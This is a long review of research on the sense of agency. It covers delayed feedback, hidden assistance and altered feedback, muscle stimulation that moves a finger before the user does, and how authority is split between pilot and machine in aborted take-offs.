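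Two findings are hard to reconcile with the comparator account. Kim and Yoshida (2024), in *Sense of agency at a gaze-contingent display with jittery temporal delay*, note that people rarely attribute a very late effect to someone else, though they should do so often if a mismatch meant "someone else did that". Given a choice between "self", "delayed" and "other", people move from "self" to "delayed" as the delay grows.

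The other finding comes from an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. Participants stood still in front of a mirror while a helper stood behind them with arms outstretched and made a series of movements. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported some control over the helper's hands. They had sent no command to their own muscles, so there was no copy of a command to base a prediction on.

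The cue-integration account, which Moore and Paul Fletcher set out in 2012, can cover both findings. According to this account, people combine several clues about whether they are in control, and give more weight to the more reliable ones. The match between prediction and result is one clue. Others include what they were told beforehand and whether they succeeded. With two clues, the usual formula for such a weighted average is:

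felt control = (r₁ × c₁ + r₂ × c₂) ÷ (r₁ + r₂)

Each c is the amount of control that a clue suggests, and each r is that clue's reliability. Suppose the dot responds quickly, so the comparison suggests a control rating of 7 out of 9, with a reliability of 4. Success has a reliability of 1, and suggests a rating of 8 if the person steered well and 5 if they steered badly. Felt control is then 7.2 after good steering and 6.6 after bad. Now suppose the dot responds late, so the comparison suggests only 3 and its reliability drops to 1. Felt control is then 5.5 after good steering and 4.0 after bad. The delay lowers both ratings, but it also increases the effect of success from 0.6 points to 1.5.

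### Steering with unseen help

Wen and colleagues tested whether success matters more when the dot responds late. Seventeen students steered a constantly moving white dot into a small square in a corner of the screen as quickly as they could. Each press of the right or left key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. The dot moved at 124 millimetres per second, so it travelled about 12 millimetres before responding at the shortest delay and 87 millimetres, nearly three times the width of the target, at the longest.

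In half of the 60 trials, the computer secretly helped. Whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target's direction, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. The researchers had told participants only that the dot might sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, participants rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

| Delay | Commands ignored when the computer helped | Effect of help on time to reach the target | Effect of help on rated control |
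|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 31.5% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| 400 milliseconds | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 milliseconds | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

Ratings of control fell with each increase in delay, as the comparator account predicts. But at the two longer delays, people felt more in control when the computer ignored nearly half of their commands. Only one participant noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading straight for the target.

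Help made people feel more in control, even though it reduced the share of their commands that took effect. By that measure, their actual control fell. But if control means being able to bring about the result one wants, their actual control rose, because the commands that help blocked were mistakes and the dot arrived sooner. The experiment shows that people judge their control partly by results, and that a long delay makes it hard for them to notice which commands did nothing.

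### How much of the effect comes from steering badly

Delay reduces felt control even when it doesn't hurt performance. In the experiment, people who had help at a delay of 400 milliseconds steered about as well as people without help at 100 milliseconds, or better, but rated their control lower. This counts against the idea that delay lowers felt control only because it makes people steer worse.

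Wen and colleagues also estimated how much delay and help affected rated control by changing how well people steered. On a standardised scale, delay had a direct effect of −0.25 on rated control and an effect of −0.11 through worse steering, which by this estimate accounted for about 30% of delay's total effect. Help had no direct effect, but it had an effect of 0.13 through better steering.

These estimates assume that good steering makes people feel in control, but feeling in control could also make people steer better. The researchers note that their statistical model fitted the data very well, but the fit was guaranteed because the model included every possible connection except the one between delay and help, which the balanced design of the experiment made zero.

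The paper's subtitle overstates the case in calling performance "more important" than the link between action and feedback. In a more detailed version of the model, which fitted the data badly, the combined effects through performance were only slightly larger than the direct effects (0.28 against 0.26). In the simpler version, they were slightly smaller.

*Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) provides stronger evidence that results matter. Its 22 participants steered a dot that responded after 250 or 750 milliseconds toward a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The screen showed "Success" if the target was white when the dot arrived and "Fail" if it was blue, so the outcome depended largely on chance.

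People succeeded roughly 50 times and failed in this way roughly 48 times. They took just as long and pressed the keys just as often in both cases, so they had steered equally well. Yet they rated their control higher after a success, when the steering was already over. The longer delay also lowered the ratings. The feeling of control, at least as people report it afterwards, therefore depends partly on the outcome.

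Knowing about the help doesn't remove its effect. Oishi and colleagues describe an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which a message before each trial said whether the computer would help. People still felt more in control with help. Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene had similarly found that players of a computer game about catching falling letters felt more in control when the program counted near misses as catches.

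### When people look out for the delay

In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017) examined whether doing well also makes a delay harder to notice. They repeated the task with delays from 0 to 480 milliseconds and analysed results from 16 students. After each trial, participants said whether the dot had responded late and rated how far their key presses had caused it to turn. The computer again helped in half the trials, ignoring about 32% of commands.

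People noticed a 480-millisecond delay less often when the computer helped, but help made no reliable difference at shorter delays. The estimated delay that each person noticed half the time was also longer with help, but only nine people's answers were regular enough to include.

This time, help didn't increase rated control at any delay, and lowered it at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues suggest that looking out for delays drew people's attention away from the goal and towards the dot's response to each command. Their instructions probably mattered too. They had told participants to give a low rating if some key presses didn't work, and a high one if the dot responded to every press, even after an obvious delay, so the ratings were closer to a report of how many commands had worked. More than half the participants noticed that the dot sometimes didn't respond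 to their commands when it was heading for the target.

A second experiment, with 16 students, had no target, and in half the trials the computer ignored 32% of commands at random. Participants rated their control lower in those trials at every delay. Except at the two longest delays, they also reported a delay more often in those trials, perhaps because they mistook missing responses for late ones. Ignoring commands seems to increase people's feeling of control only when it helps them reach a goal they care about.

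The link between success and noticing a delay is less certain. Even without help, people who said the dot was late had taken longer to reach the target. Bad steering may have made the delay more noticeable, but longer trials also gave people more time to notice it.

These results may also fit an explanation that doesn't involve comparing predictions with outcomes. *Delay and Speed of Visual Feedback of a Keystroke Cause Illusory Heaviness* describes the idea that people feel in control when they perceive an action and its effect as belonging together, and that a long delay makes them seem separate. Wen and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Takahiro Kawabe and colleagues that supports this idea. When separate tones accompanied the key press and its visual effect, people noticed shorter delays and felt less in control than when the tones were synchronised.

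### How long is too long?

People notice delays much shorter than those at which they stop thinking they caused an effect. Osumi, Nobusako and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship and difference between delay detection ability and judgment*, measured both in the same 58 people. In one task, participants moved a hidden finger, watched it on delayed video and judged whether the video was in sync with their movement. In the other, they pressed a button, saw a square jump after a delay of up to a second, and said whether they had caused the jump.

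Two other sources give figures for longer delays. In *Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display*, people moved part of a display with their eyes. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*, a review of research relevant to artificial limbs, describes an experiment in which people could attribute a delayed movement to themselves or to an outside cause.

| What came late | What people reported | Delay |
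|---|---|---|
| Video of their own finger (Osumi and colleagues) | Noticed the delay half the time | 184 milliseconds |
| Jump of a square after a button press (Osumi and colleagues) | Denied causing the jump half the time | 566 milliseconds |
| Display that followed their eyes (*Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display*) | Chose "self" less often | About 200 milliseconds |
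| Display that followed their eyes (*Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display*) | Still attributed control to themselves | 4 seconds |
| Their own movement (*A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*) | Still chose themselves over an outside cause | Up to 1.1 seconds |

The figures vary so much partly because the questions differ. At 300 milliseconds, many people can tell that something is late but still know that they caused it. The eye-movement paper compares this to using a coffee machine, where the coffee may take a minute to arrive but nobody doubts who pressed the button. In its explanation, a delay of about 200 milliseconds disrupts the immediate feeling of agency, while the considered judgement survives much longer delays.

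The averages aren't sharp cut-offs either. Osumi and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (t − T)))

P(t) is the chance that a person denies causing the jump at delay t, T is the delay at which that chance is 50%, and a is how steeply the chance rises with delay. For example, if T is 566 milliseconds and a is 0.01, the person denies causing the jump 16% of the time at 400 milliseconds and 79% of the time at 700.

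People who were quicker to notice a delay were only slightly quicker to deny authorship (correlation 0.28), which suggests that judging authorship involves more than detecting a mismatch. However, one task showed people their own finger and the other showed a square, and this difference may explain some of the gap between 184 and 566 milliseconds.

The feeling of control also depends on which part of an action is delayed. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* (David, Skoruppa and colleagues, 2016), 15 people tapped a finger under a screen that showed a virtual hand. The tap produced a click or changed the colour of a virtual button. The researchers delayed either the virtual hand's movement or the outcome by up to 600 milliseconds and asked participants whether the action had been theirs or another person's.

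The researchers expected a late hand movement to reduce the feeling of control more than a late outcome, but "it was me" answers fell faster when the outcome was late. Metcalfe and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, but their experiment made the movement inaccurate instead of late. Villa and Tidoni (2018) found that a wrong movement lowered felt control at any delay, whereas a missed goal did so only when the delay was short, so no simple ranking of movement and outcome fits all three results.

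Isono and Yanagisawa cite Wen's 2019 review, *Does delay in feedback diminish sense of agency?*, for the conclusion that the size of delay's effect depends on the task. A designer therefore can't treat 566 milliseconds, or any other single number, as a safe limit. In the dot experiments, felt control was already lower at 400 milliseconds than at 100, although people pressing a button once would mostly still have said they caused the effect at that delay. Ratings can fall at delays much shorter than those that change a yes-or-no answer. Yang and Yanagisawa reported in 2021 that delay lowered felt control in the same way for single and continuous actions, though continuous steering may also be harder to judge because people often give another command before the last one takes effect.

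### Getting used to a delay

People learn when to expect an effect, and that changes how a delay feels. Haering and Kiesel, in *Was it me when it happened too early?*, found that experience with delayed effects shapes the sense of agency, including for effects that come sooner than usual. After people practise with an effect that always arrives 250 milliseconds late, how much control they feel depends closely on whether it arrives at its usual time. This fits easily into the comparator account, because the brain can learn to predict a late result.

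The adjustment can even reverse the perceived order of events. *Recalibration of perceived agency transfers across modalities*, by Arikan et al., reports that people who have adapted to a delay may perceive an immediate effect as coming before the action that caused it. Removing a delay that an operator is used to might therefore feel strange at first.

Most of the steering experiments gave people little chance to adapt to a delay. Wen changed the delay at random from trial to trial, and Isono and Yanagisawa had participants steer without any delay before each test to reset their expectations. These methods are good for comparing delays, but they may exaggerate how much a constant 400-millisecond delay weakens the feeling of control for someone who works with it all day.

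Real networks rarely have a constant delay. A variable delay seems likely to be worse, since it is harder to learn, but the evidence is mixed. Isono and Yanagisawa found that variability affected neither performance nor felt control. However, their "high" variance of 1,000 square milliseconds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 32 milliseconds, which is small compared with average delays of 200 to 800 milliseconds.

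Mizuhara and Uhlhaas (2021) used much larger variations in delay in *The Role of Temporal Contingency and Integrity of Visual Inputs*. Forty people traced a wavy line with a cursor whose delay kept changing. The more the delay varied, the less confident they were that they were moving the cursor. But the average delay also rose, from about 0.1 seconds in the steadiest condition to 1.7 seconds in the most variable one, so the longer delay could explain the result.

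Kim and Yoshida had 11 people search for a Chinese character on a display that was sharp only where they were looking. The sharp area followed their eyes after a delay that varied over a range of 100 milliseconds. Participants' sense of authorship was clearly weaker once the shortest delay in the range reached 94 milliseconds. By comparing their results with those for constant delays, the researchers concluded that the shortest delay matters more than the average or the longest. They needed this comparison because the three always differed by the same amounts in their own experiment. If they are right, reducing a network's minimum delay would do more for the feeling of control than smoothing out its occasional long delays. Their conclusion rests on a small group and an unusual task.

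### Showing where the machine will go

The delay can't always be shortened. Signals to a distant robot, for example, take time to travel there and back. A predictive display can instead show the operator what their commands are about to do.

Isono and Yanagisawa tested one with a driving task. Participants used a joystick to move a red square left and right, keeping it on a winding course that scrolled down the screen. The square responded after an average of 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds. In some trials, a line extended from the square to the place where it would be once the delay had passed. The sideways position of the line's tip was:

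tip = current position + speed set by the joystick × delay

For example, if the joystick is set to move the square right at 110 pixels per second and the delay is 0.8 seconds, the tip is 88 pixels to the right of the square. The driver can steer the tip along the course and let the square follow.

With a delay of 800 milliseconds, the display helped people stay on the course better and feel more in control. At 400 milliseconds, they felt more in control even though they didn't steer measurably better, perhaps because they could see straight away that the joystick was doing something. These results are encouraging because the line gives people accurate information without taking any decisions away from them. The number of participants is unclear, since the paper reports 24 students but lists 15 men and 6 women.

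The display is limited because it uses only the joystick's present position. Suppose the delay is 0.8 seconds, and the driver has just pushed the joystick fully to the right for 0.4 seconds and let it return to the centre. The square will still move 88 pixels to the right as those commands take effect, but the line already points straight ahead. In the researchers' simulation, the display lowered felt control on a more winding course when the delay was 0.8 seconds or longer. Adding up all the commands that haven't taken effect yet should reduce this problem.

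### Acknowledging the command

A simpler idea is to acknowledge each command at once, with a click or a light, even if the result comes later. This gives the person an immediate effect to connect with their action. Immediate effects seem to help people learn. In *How agency shapes behavior and performance*, people formed a stronger link between a stimulus and their response when an effect followed at once than when it came 600 milliseconds later.

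But that experiment compared prompt effects with late ones, and didn't test whether confirming a command helps when its effect is late. Berberian's simulator confirmed each command immediately at every setting, so we can't tell from the results whether the confirmation helped.

David's finger-tapping experiment gives some reason to doubt that acknowledging a command preserves the feeling of control. When the click or colour change came late, people had already seen the virtual hand move on time, which is a kind of acknowledgement, but they still became less likely to say that the action was theirs. In Didion's experiments, people perceived the computer's reply as closer in time to their keypress only when no beep came in between. People might therefore feel in control of the acknowledgement rather than the result that matters, though Didion's two studies also differed in other ways. A light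 that confirms a command is still useful because the operator then knows not to send the command again.

### Making the result look better than it was

Changing what people see can also strengthen their feeling of control. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues, 2021), 15 people wore a virtual-reality headset and traced a circle with one hand. Instead of the hand, they saw a ball that showed its position, and in some trials the ball lagged behind the hand by 600 milliseconds.

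In half the trials, the computer put the ball halfway between the hand's actual position and the nearest point on the circle. If the hand was 4 centimetres off the line, the ball appeared only 2 centimetres off. People rated their control of the ball higher in these trials, with or without the delay, but their hands strayed further from the circle. Because they saw only half of each error, they had less reason to correct it. Fourteen of the participants later did a similar task with a one-kilogram weight on the wrist instead of a delay, and again felt more in control when the computer moved the ball.

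This is the clearest case of a remedy that raises felt control while lowering actual control. Aoyagi and colleagues had good reason to try it, because after a stroke people may find that a limb no longer does what they expect, and recovery is slow and frustrating. If the picture makes their efforts look more successful, they may be more willing to keep practising. The researchers tested only healthy people and didn't measure whether the altered picture helped anyone learn, so the benefit to patients is untested.

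Whether such a remedy is a benefit or a deception depends on what the person uses the feeling of control for. In a practice session, a patient mainly needs encouragement, a therapist can watch the real hand, and nothing is damaged if the hand strays. But someone guiding a robot arm past a pipe needs to feel when they are losing control. If the arm is 4 centimetres off its path and there are only 3 centimetres to spare, a display that shows an error of 2 centimetres will make them feel in control even though the arm is hitting the pipe.

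Wen's hidden help is a harder case because it did get the dot to the target sooner, which is what people wanted. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* recommends combining this kind of assistance with continuous hands-on operation to maintain the feeling of control, although too much automation can weaken that feeling. But the participants didn't know how many of their mistakes the computer was blocking. Someone who trains with this help could overestimate their own skill and be unprepared when the help stops. These experiments don't show how serious that problem would be, because no participant had to continue without the help after coming to rely on it.

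Hidden help also affects how responsible people feel. Isono and Yanagisawa note that people who feel in control tend to feel more responsible for what happens. This is useful if it makes an operator more careful, but unfair if operators blame themselves for an accident in which the machine overruled them. It could also mislead investigators who rely on the operator's account.

The strongest argument against hiding the help is that it may be unnecessary. Inoue's participants knew when the computer was assisting them and still felt more in control. A designer could therefore tell operators what the machine is correcting, and perhaps show each blocked command, without expecting to lose all the benefit. Altered feedback, however, works by giving people a false picture of their own movements. Aoyagi's participants believed the ball showed where their hand really was, and another experiment would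 have to test whether the effect remains when people know the feedback is altered.

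## A machine that moves the finger first: muscle stimulation

In the steering experiments, people's actions took effect too late. A machine can also act too early, by using electrical muscle stimulation to move a person before they move themselves. Electrodes on the skin send a brief current into a muscle, which contracts whether or not the person wants it to. The technique comes from rehabilitation medicine, and designers have since used it to make people drum in time or catch a falling object. Users often reported that the movement didn't feel like their own. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested whether people still feel in control if the machine moves them only slightly sooner than they would have moved.

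### Tapping a target with help

Twelve people held one hand over a touchscreen, with the ring finger free to move. A target appeared at unpredictable intervals, and they tapped it as fast as they could. In each of 50 trials, a single electrical pulse to a forearm muscle bent the finger onto the screen. The computer timed the pulse at random, between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling the pulse caused. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

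When the pulse came just as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average was 6.81, but people gained no time because they would have tapped by then anyway. When the pulse came between these two times, many taps were faster than the person's usual reaction time and still got the highest rating. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the stimulation.

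Kasahara and colleagues suggest that this works because people take around 200 milliseconds to become aware of their intention to move. If the machine moves the finger during that time, the wish to tap and the tap seem to happen at the same time. The comparator account could also explain this, because the movement is the one the brain predicted, only slightly early. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

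### How much of a head start people accept

The head start is how much sooner the finger taps with stimulation than it usually would. Kasahara and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to everyone's results:

felt control = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (head start − 77.6)))

The head start is in milliseconds. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make felt control rise with the head start, contrary to its own graph.)

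| Head start | Felt control according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | 0.79 |
| 40 milliseconds | 0.65 |
| 80 milliseconds | 0.49 |
| 120 milliseconds | 0.33 |
| 160 milliseconds | 0.20 |

The curve for felt control falls by about 0.15 for each extra 40 milliseconds, both before and after the 80 milliseconds that the researchers chose as the best compromise. They described a dramatic drop beyond that point, but the curve does not steepen there. The decline also varied between participants. When the head start grew from 100 to 160 milliseconds, one participant's fitted curve fell from 0.72 to 0.26, and another's only from 0.55 to 0.38.

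A designer sets the timing by working backwards from the person's usual reaction time. Suppose someone usually taps 280 milliseconds after the target appears, and the finger lands 40 milliseconds after the pulse. For a head start of 80 milliseconds, the pulse has to come 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target appears.

Some tasks need less help than the machine can give. An earlier system called Wired Muscle helped people catch a pen that someone else dropped. A sensor on the dropper's arm detected the release, and the system closed the catcher's hand 60 milliseconds later. People usually take about 250 milliseconds to react, but can still catch the pen if their hand closes by 200. The system gave them a head start of 190 milliseconds when 50 would have been enough. According to the formula, waiting until 200 milliseconds would raise felt control from 0.13 to 0.62 (the paper gives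 0.18 and 0.65). Kasahara and colleagues calculated this but didn't test a slower version.

### The same pulse with and without an intention

In a second experiment, 12 new participants received the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. When they relaxed and let the machine tap, their ratings averaged 1.1. When they were also trying to tap, their ratings were clearly higher, even though the finger landed at about the same time. Ratings were highest, averaging 6.4, when the pulse only tingled and participants tapped by themselves.

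So the movement has to match what the person is trying to do, though some of the difference may come from the instructions, because people told to relax know they aren't supposed to tap. But when the pulse came too soon, as the target appeared, people who were trying to tap didn't feel detectably more in control than when they relaxed.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the 80-millisecond figure. The participants' usual reaction time averaged 229 milliseconds rather than 280, so the same calculation gives an average head start of only about 29 milliseconds. The fastest person, at 180 milliseconds, would have moved before the machine acted, while the slowest, at 350, would have had a head start of 150.

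### Replications and newer measurements

Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, repeated the first experiment with 18 people and a more precise sensor. With a head start of 40 milliseconds, felt control stayed above 0.5 for 15 of them. This is a stricter criterion than the one used for the 2019 figure, which was the head start at which the average fell to 0.5. A designer who wants most users to feel in control can therefore use a head start of up to about 40 milliseconds.

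The ratings also depend on what people compare the stimulation with. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) tested the 2019 technique with 12 people and found lower ratings than the original study had. The other two conditions in the 2025 experiment did not force the finger to move. Participants in 2019 had also felt the machine move a relaxed finger, which may have made the assisted taps seem more like their own.

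Nagai and colleagues (2024) tested a related method at Osaka University in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*. Participants held down a switch, released it and pressed it again. Releasing the switch triggered an electrical pulse to the muscle after a delay of 0 to 100 milliseconds. The researchers tried six delays with 17 people and judged 20 milliseconds the best, because it sped up the press and was the only one with reliable binding between the press and a later tone.

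That choice is open to doubt. At the 20-millisecond delay, people perceived the press 23 milliseconds later on average when a tone followed, the same shift as when they pressed without help. A 60-millisecond delay produced a larger average shift, 31 milliseconds, but the results varied more between people. Ratings of control at 20 milliseconds were also no higher than at most other delays, and lower than for unaided presses. In a later experiment with ten people, ratings with and without help didn't differ reliably, but with so few people a real difference could easily be missed.

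The preprint *Moderate Electrical Muscle Stimulation During Voluntary Movement* reports that people can receive moderate stimulation while moving their wrists without losing any of their feeling of control.

### Does the speed last?

In the second part of the 2021 study, 17 of the participants trained with the stimulation to see whether they would stay faster without it. On separate days, they trained with a large head start, a small one or none. In each session, they did 30 taps without stimulation, then two rounds of 30 with it, each followed by 30 without it.

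| When the machine acted during training | Average improvement afterwards |
|---|---|
| As soon as the light flashed | 3.9 milliseconds |
| In time for a 40-millisecond head start | 8.1 milliseconds |
| After the person would normally have tapped | −0.9 milliseconds |

Only the small head start reliably shortened reaction times, by about 4%. Kasahara and colleagues concluded that feeling in control is key to keeping the extra speed. But the difference between the small and large head starts was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that one trains people better than the other.

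Even if small head starts work better, the feeling of control may not be the reason. A tap 40 milliseconds early is close to what the person can already do, which alone may make it easier to learn from. Motivation may also matter, since three people said the large head start discouraged them. The researchers tested people only minutes after training, so how long the improvement lasts is unknown.

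### When the machine chooses differently

All these tasks had only one possible action, so the machine couldn't trigger the wrong one. *Whose Touch is This?* (Tajima et al., 2022) gave 15 participants a choice. They saw the word "blue" in red letters on one side of a screen and "red" in blue letters on the other. They had to follow an instruction such as "touch red text" or "touch red color" by tapping with the hand on the matching side. Without stimulation, they took about 516 milliseconds and were right 77% of the time. In the main experiment, the machine moved either the correct or the incorrect finger 100 to 600 milliseconds after the words appeared.

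When the person and machine tapped on the same side, people felt gradually more in control as the pulse came later, as in the 2019 experiment. When they tapped on different sides, the feeling of control depended sharply on which tapped first. People felt in control if they tapped first and mostly didn't if the machine did, even when the machine gave the right answer.

This limits what a well-timed head start can achieve. If the machine makes the movement the person intended, it saves only a fraction of a second. It helps more when it prevents a mistake, but then the person doesn't feel they acted. Tajima and colleagues accept losing that feeling for the sake of safety, such as when the machine stops someone from touching a hot object. The same reasoning applies to systems that override a pilot.

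People also gave higher ratings for correct answers than for incorrect ones when they and the machine tapped the same answer. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to take credit for success, which would fit Wen's finding that people feel more in control when hidden help improves their steering. But they counted any trial with taps on only one answer as agreement, even if the machine tapped the wrong answer and the person gave up before tapping the right one. Such trials could have lowered the ratings for wrong answers.

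With more options, the machine has to predict what the person will choose. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and gives a 40-millisecond head start. Over 100 choices, it saves 3.6 seconds and forces ten actions the person didn't choose. Tajima and colleagues recommend that a system give no help when it isn't confident in its prediction.

### Waiting for the person to start

A machine can wait until a person has begun to act on a choice, so that it doesn't have to predict the choice. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built such a device in *Myo Action*. When someone decides to tap, electrical activity appears in the muscle shortly before the finger moves. The device detects this activity and stimulates the same muscle about 0.3 milliseconds later. This still saves time because a stimulated muscle builds force faster than one contracting naturally, which tends to start with its slower, weaker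 fibres.

In a simple tapping task, the device reduced the average reaction time of 12 people from 199 to 175 milliseconds. They then had to tap for a green light but not for a red one. The researchers compared the device with stimulation at a fixed time, as in the 2019 experiment.

| | Stimulation at a fixed time | Stimulation after the muscle became active |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time to green | 232 milliseconds | 242 milliseconds |
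| Felt control on green, out of 7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Felt control on red, out of 7 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct responses | 50.4% | 89.2% |

Stimulation at a fixed time was slightly faster, but it made people tap at nearly every red light. The newer device usually did not fire when people decided not to move, although it sometimes did so by mistake. In practice trials without stimulation, people had averaged 258 milliseconds, so the device made them about 16 milliseconds faster when they had to make a decision.

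The gain is small because the device speeds up only the last step. The person still has to see the light and decide what to do. The device also can't correct a bad decision, so if someone starts to tap at a red light, the device will probably finish the tap before they can stop.

*Primed Action* tested a magnetic pulse that made the brain's movement area easier to activate but was too weak to move the hand. People felt much more in control than with muscle stimulation, but the main analysis found no reliable difference in speed. A further analysis suggested a gain of about 8 milliseconds over a sham pulse.

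### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

People can often tell when a machine has made them do something they didn't intend. In *Myo Action*, participants gave very low ratings when the fixed-time pulse made them tap at a red light, but they rarely managed to resist it. To correct the machine, a person needs enough time to stop the action or a way to undo it. Tajima's participants had neither, because the first tap decided the answer.

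Errors the person shares with the machine may be harder to catch. If both are about to tap the wrong word, the movement feels intended, and the head start leaves the person less time to reconsider. Tajima's participants felt less in control after such errors, but they gave their ratings after the screen had shown whether the answer was right. The ratings therefore can't show whether they would have noticed the mistake themselves.

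People can also miss small differences between their own movement and the machine's. Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Nielsen and Christensen (2014), in *Sense of agency is related to gamma band coupling*, had 12 people draw lines with a hand they couldn't see while a cursor appeared on a screen. Even when the computer generated the cursor's movement, they reported being in control about half the time. The researchers designed the task to make people unsure, so the figure doesn't apply to machines in general. But it means a person who feels they acted may not have checked or noticed what the machine changed.

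The brain may register some mismatches that a machine could use as a warning. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes experiments with a paralysed man whose brain implant controls muscle stimulation in his hand. Activity in the movement area of his brain reflected whether the feedback matched the movement he intended, and varied with how much control he reported feeling. These signals came after the movement, so they might help a machine undo an error but would be too late to prevent it.

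## Seconds before a crash: aborted take-offs and automatic pull-ups

People may die if a machine wrongly overrules a pilot or fails to step in when the pilot can't act, whereas a muscle stimulator that moves the wrong finger only makes the user give a wrong answer. In the 1990s, Inagaki studied one such case in aviation, in which an engine alarm sounds while an airliner is accelerating down the runway. In a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), he asked whether the pilot or a computer should decide whether to stop.

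### The last moment to stop

The usual rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. At V1 or above, the pilot should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

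The pilot can make two kinds of mistake. One is to abort a take-off that should have continued, either because the alarm was false or because it was too late to stop. The other is to continue a take-off that cannot succeed.

Inagaki notes that pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Designers silence some alarms at this point to avoid distracting the crew. For example, the engine fire bell may not ring until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1.

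According to Inagaki's chapter, pilots abort about one take-off in 3,000. About one abort in 1,000, or one take-off in three million, ends with the aircraft running off the runway. In 58% of these overruns, the pilot had started to abort above V1. Continuing the take-off or braking correctly could have prevented 80% of the overruns.

### Who should decide?

Inagaki's model includes false alarms and the time a pilot takes to respond. The pilot may also misjudge the alarm or be unable to tell whether it is true. An unsure pilot either trusts the alarm and assumes the engine has failed, or distrusts it and assumes the engine is working. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation.

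The model then compares the expected loss when the pilot or the machine decides:

expected loss = sum of (probability of each outcome × its cost)

The comparison depends on how much time is left before V1.

| When the alarm sounds | Lower expected loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot | Pilot |
| Nearer V1 | Depends on the situation | Depends on the situation |
| Too late for the pilot to start braking by V1, but not for the machine | Depends on the situation | Depends on the situation |
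| Too late for either | Machine | Machine, which always continues the take-off |

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 alarms are true. Stopping from a low speed counts as a loss of 1 unit, and running off the runway counts as a loss of 100. Continuing from V1 with a failed engine counts as a loss of 5, because of the emergency landing. Continuing with working engines counts as no loss.

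Far below V1, a machine that responds to every alarm by aborting stops all 100 take-offs, so the average loss is 1.0. A pilot has time to check whether the alarm is false. If the pilot recognises 15 of the 20 false alarms and aborts the other 85 take-offs, the average loss is 0.85. This assumes that a pilot who at first doubts a true alarm can still stop safely a little later.

At V1, the machine always continues the take-off. The 80 emergency landings produce a loss of 400 units, an average of 4.0 per case. Suppose the pilot wrongly tries to stop in 10 of the 100 cases, 8 of them with a failed engine. The ten overruns produce a loss of 1,000 units and the remaining 72 emergency landings a loss of 360, so the average is 13.6.

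The machine does better at V1 because the pilot may not realise that it is too late to stop. The engine may have failed just below V1, where the rule is to abort, but the aircraft passes V1 before the pilot can react. Inagaki also found that, in the model, unsure pilots do better if they distrust the alarm, because they are then more willing to continue.

Inagaki's proof that neither the human nor the machine should always have authority applies only to his model, which considers just engine alarms. A machine that always continued the take-off at V1 could make a terrible mistake in the rare case that the aircraft was too damaged to fly.

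### Showing the decision instead of the fault

A pilot who sees an "Engine failure" message must still work out whether to stop, since the correct response is to abort before V1 and continue after it. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. If a "Go" message prevented all ten mistaken aborts in the example, the pilot's average loss at V1 would fall from 13.6 to 4.0, the same as the machine's. His model also gives equal losses at this point.

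However, the display can't make the pilot react faster. Suppose the alarm sounds one second before V1, when only the machine can still start braking in time. If the machine aborts, the high-speed stop means a loss of 3 units. The pilot has to continue, at an average loss of 5 × (1 − f), where f is the share of alarms that are false. That loss is 4 units when 20% of alarms are false, so aborting is better. When more than 40% are false, it is below 3 units, and it would be better to let the pilot continue.

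In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found experimentally that "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. They also noted that such advice is "time-fragile", because an "Abort" message that is right just before V1 is wrong a moment later. They suggested that this might affect people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and proposed a display showing how long the advice remained valid. In other experiments that year, the same researchers found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and machine.

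### Leaks and bursts in a simulated plant

Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh tested shifting authority in a different emergency. Thirty students ran a simulated central heating plant, keeping an apartment at the right temperature while watching for damaged pipes. They had to send a repair crew to a leak but shut the plant down for a burst. Depending on the group, 100%, 90% or 70% of the computer's warnings correctly distinguished leaks from bursts.

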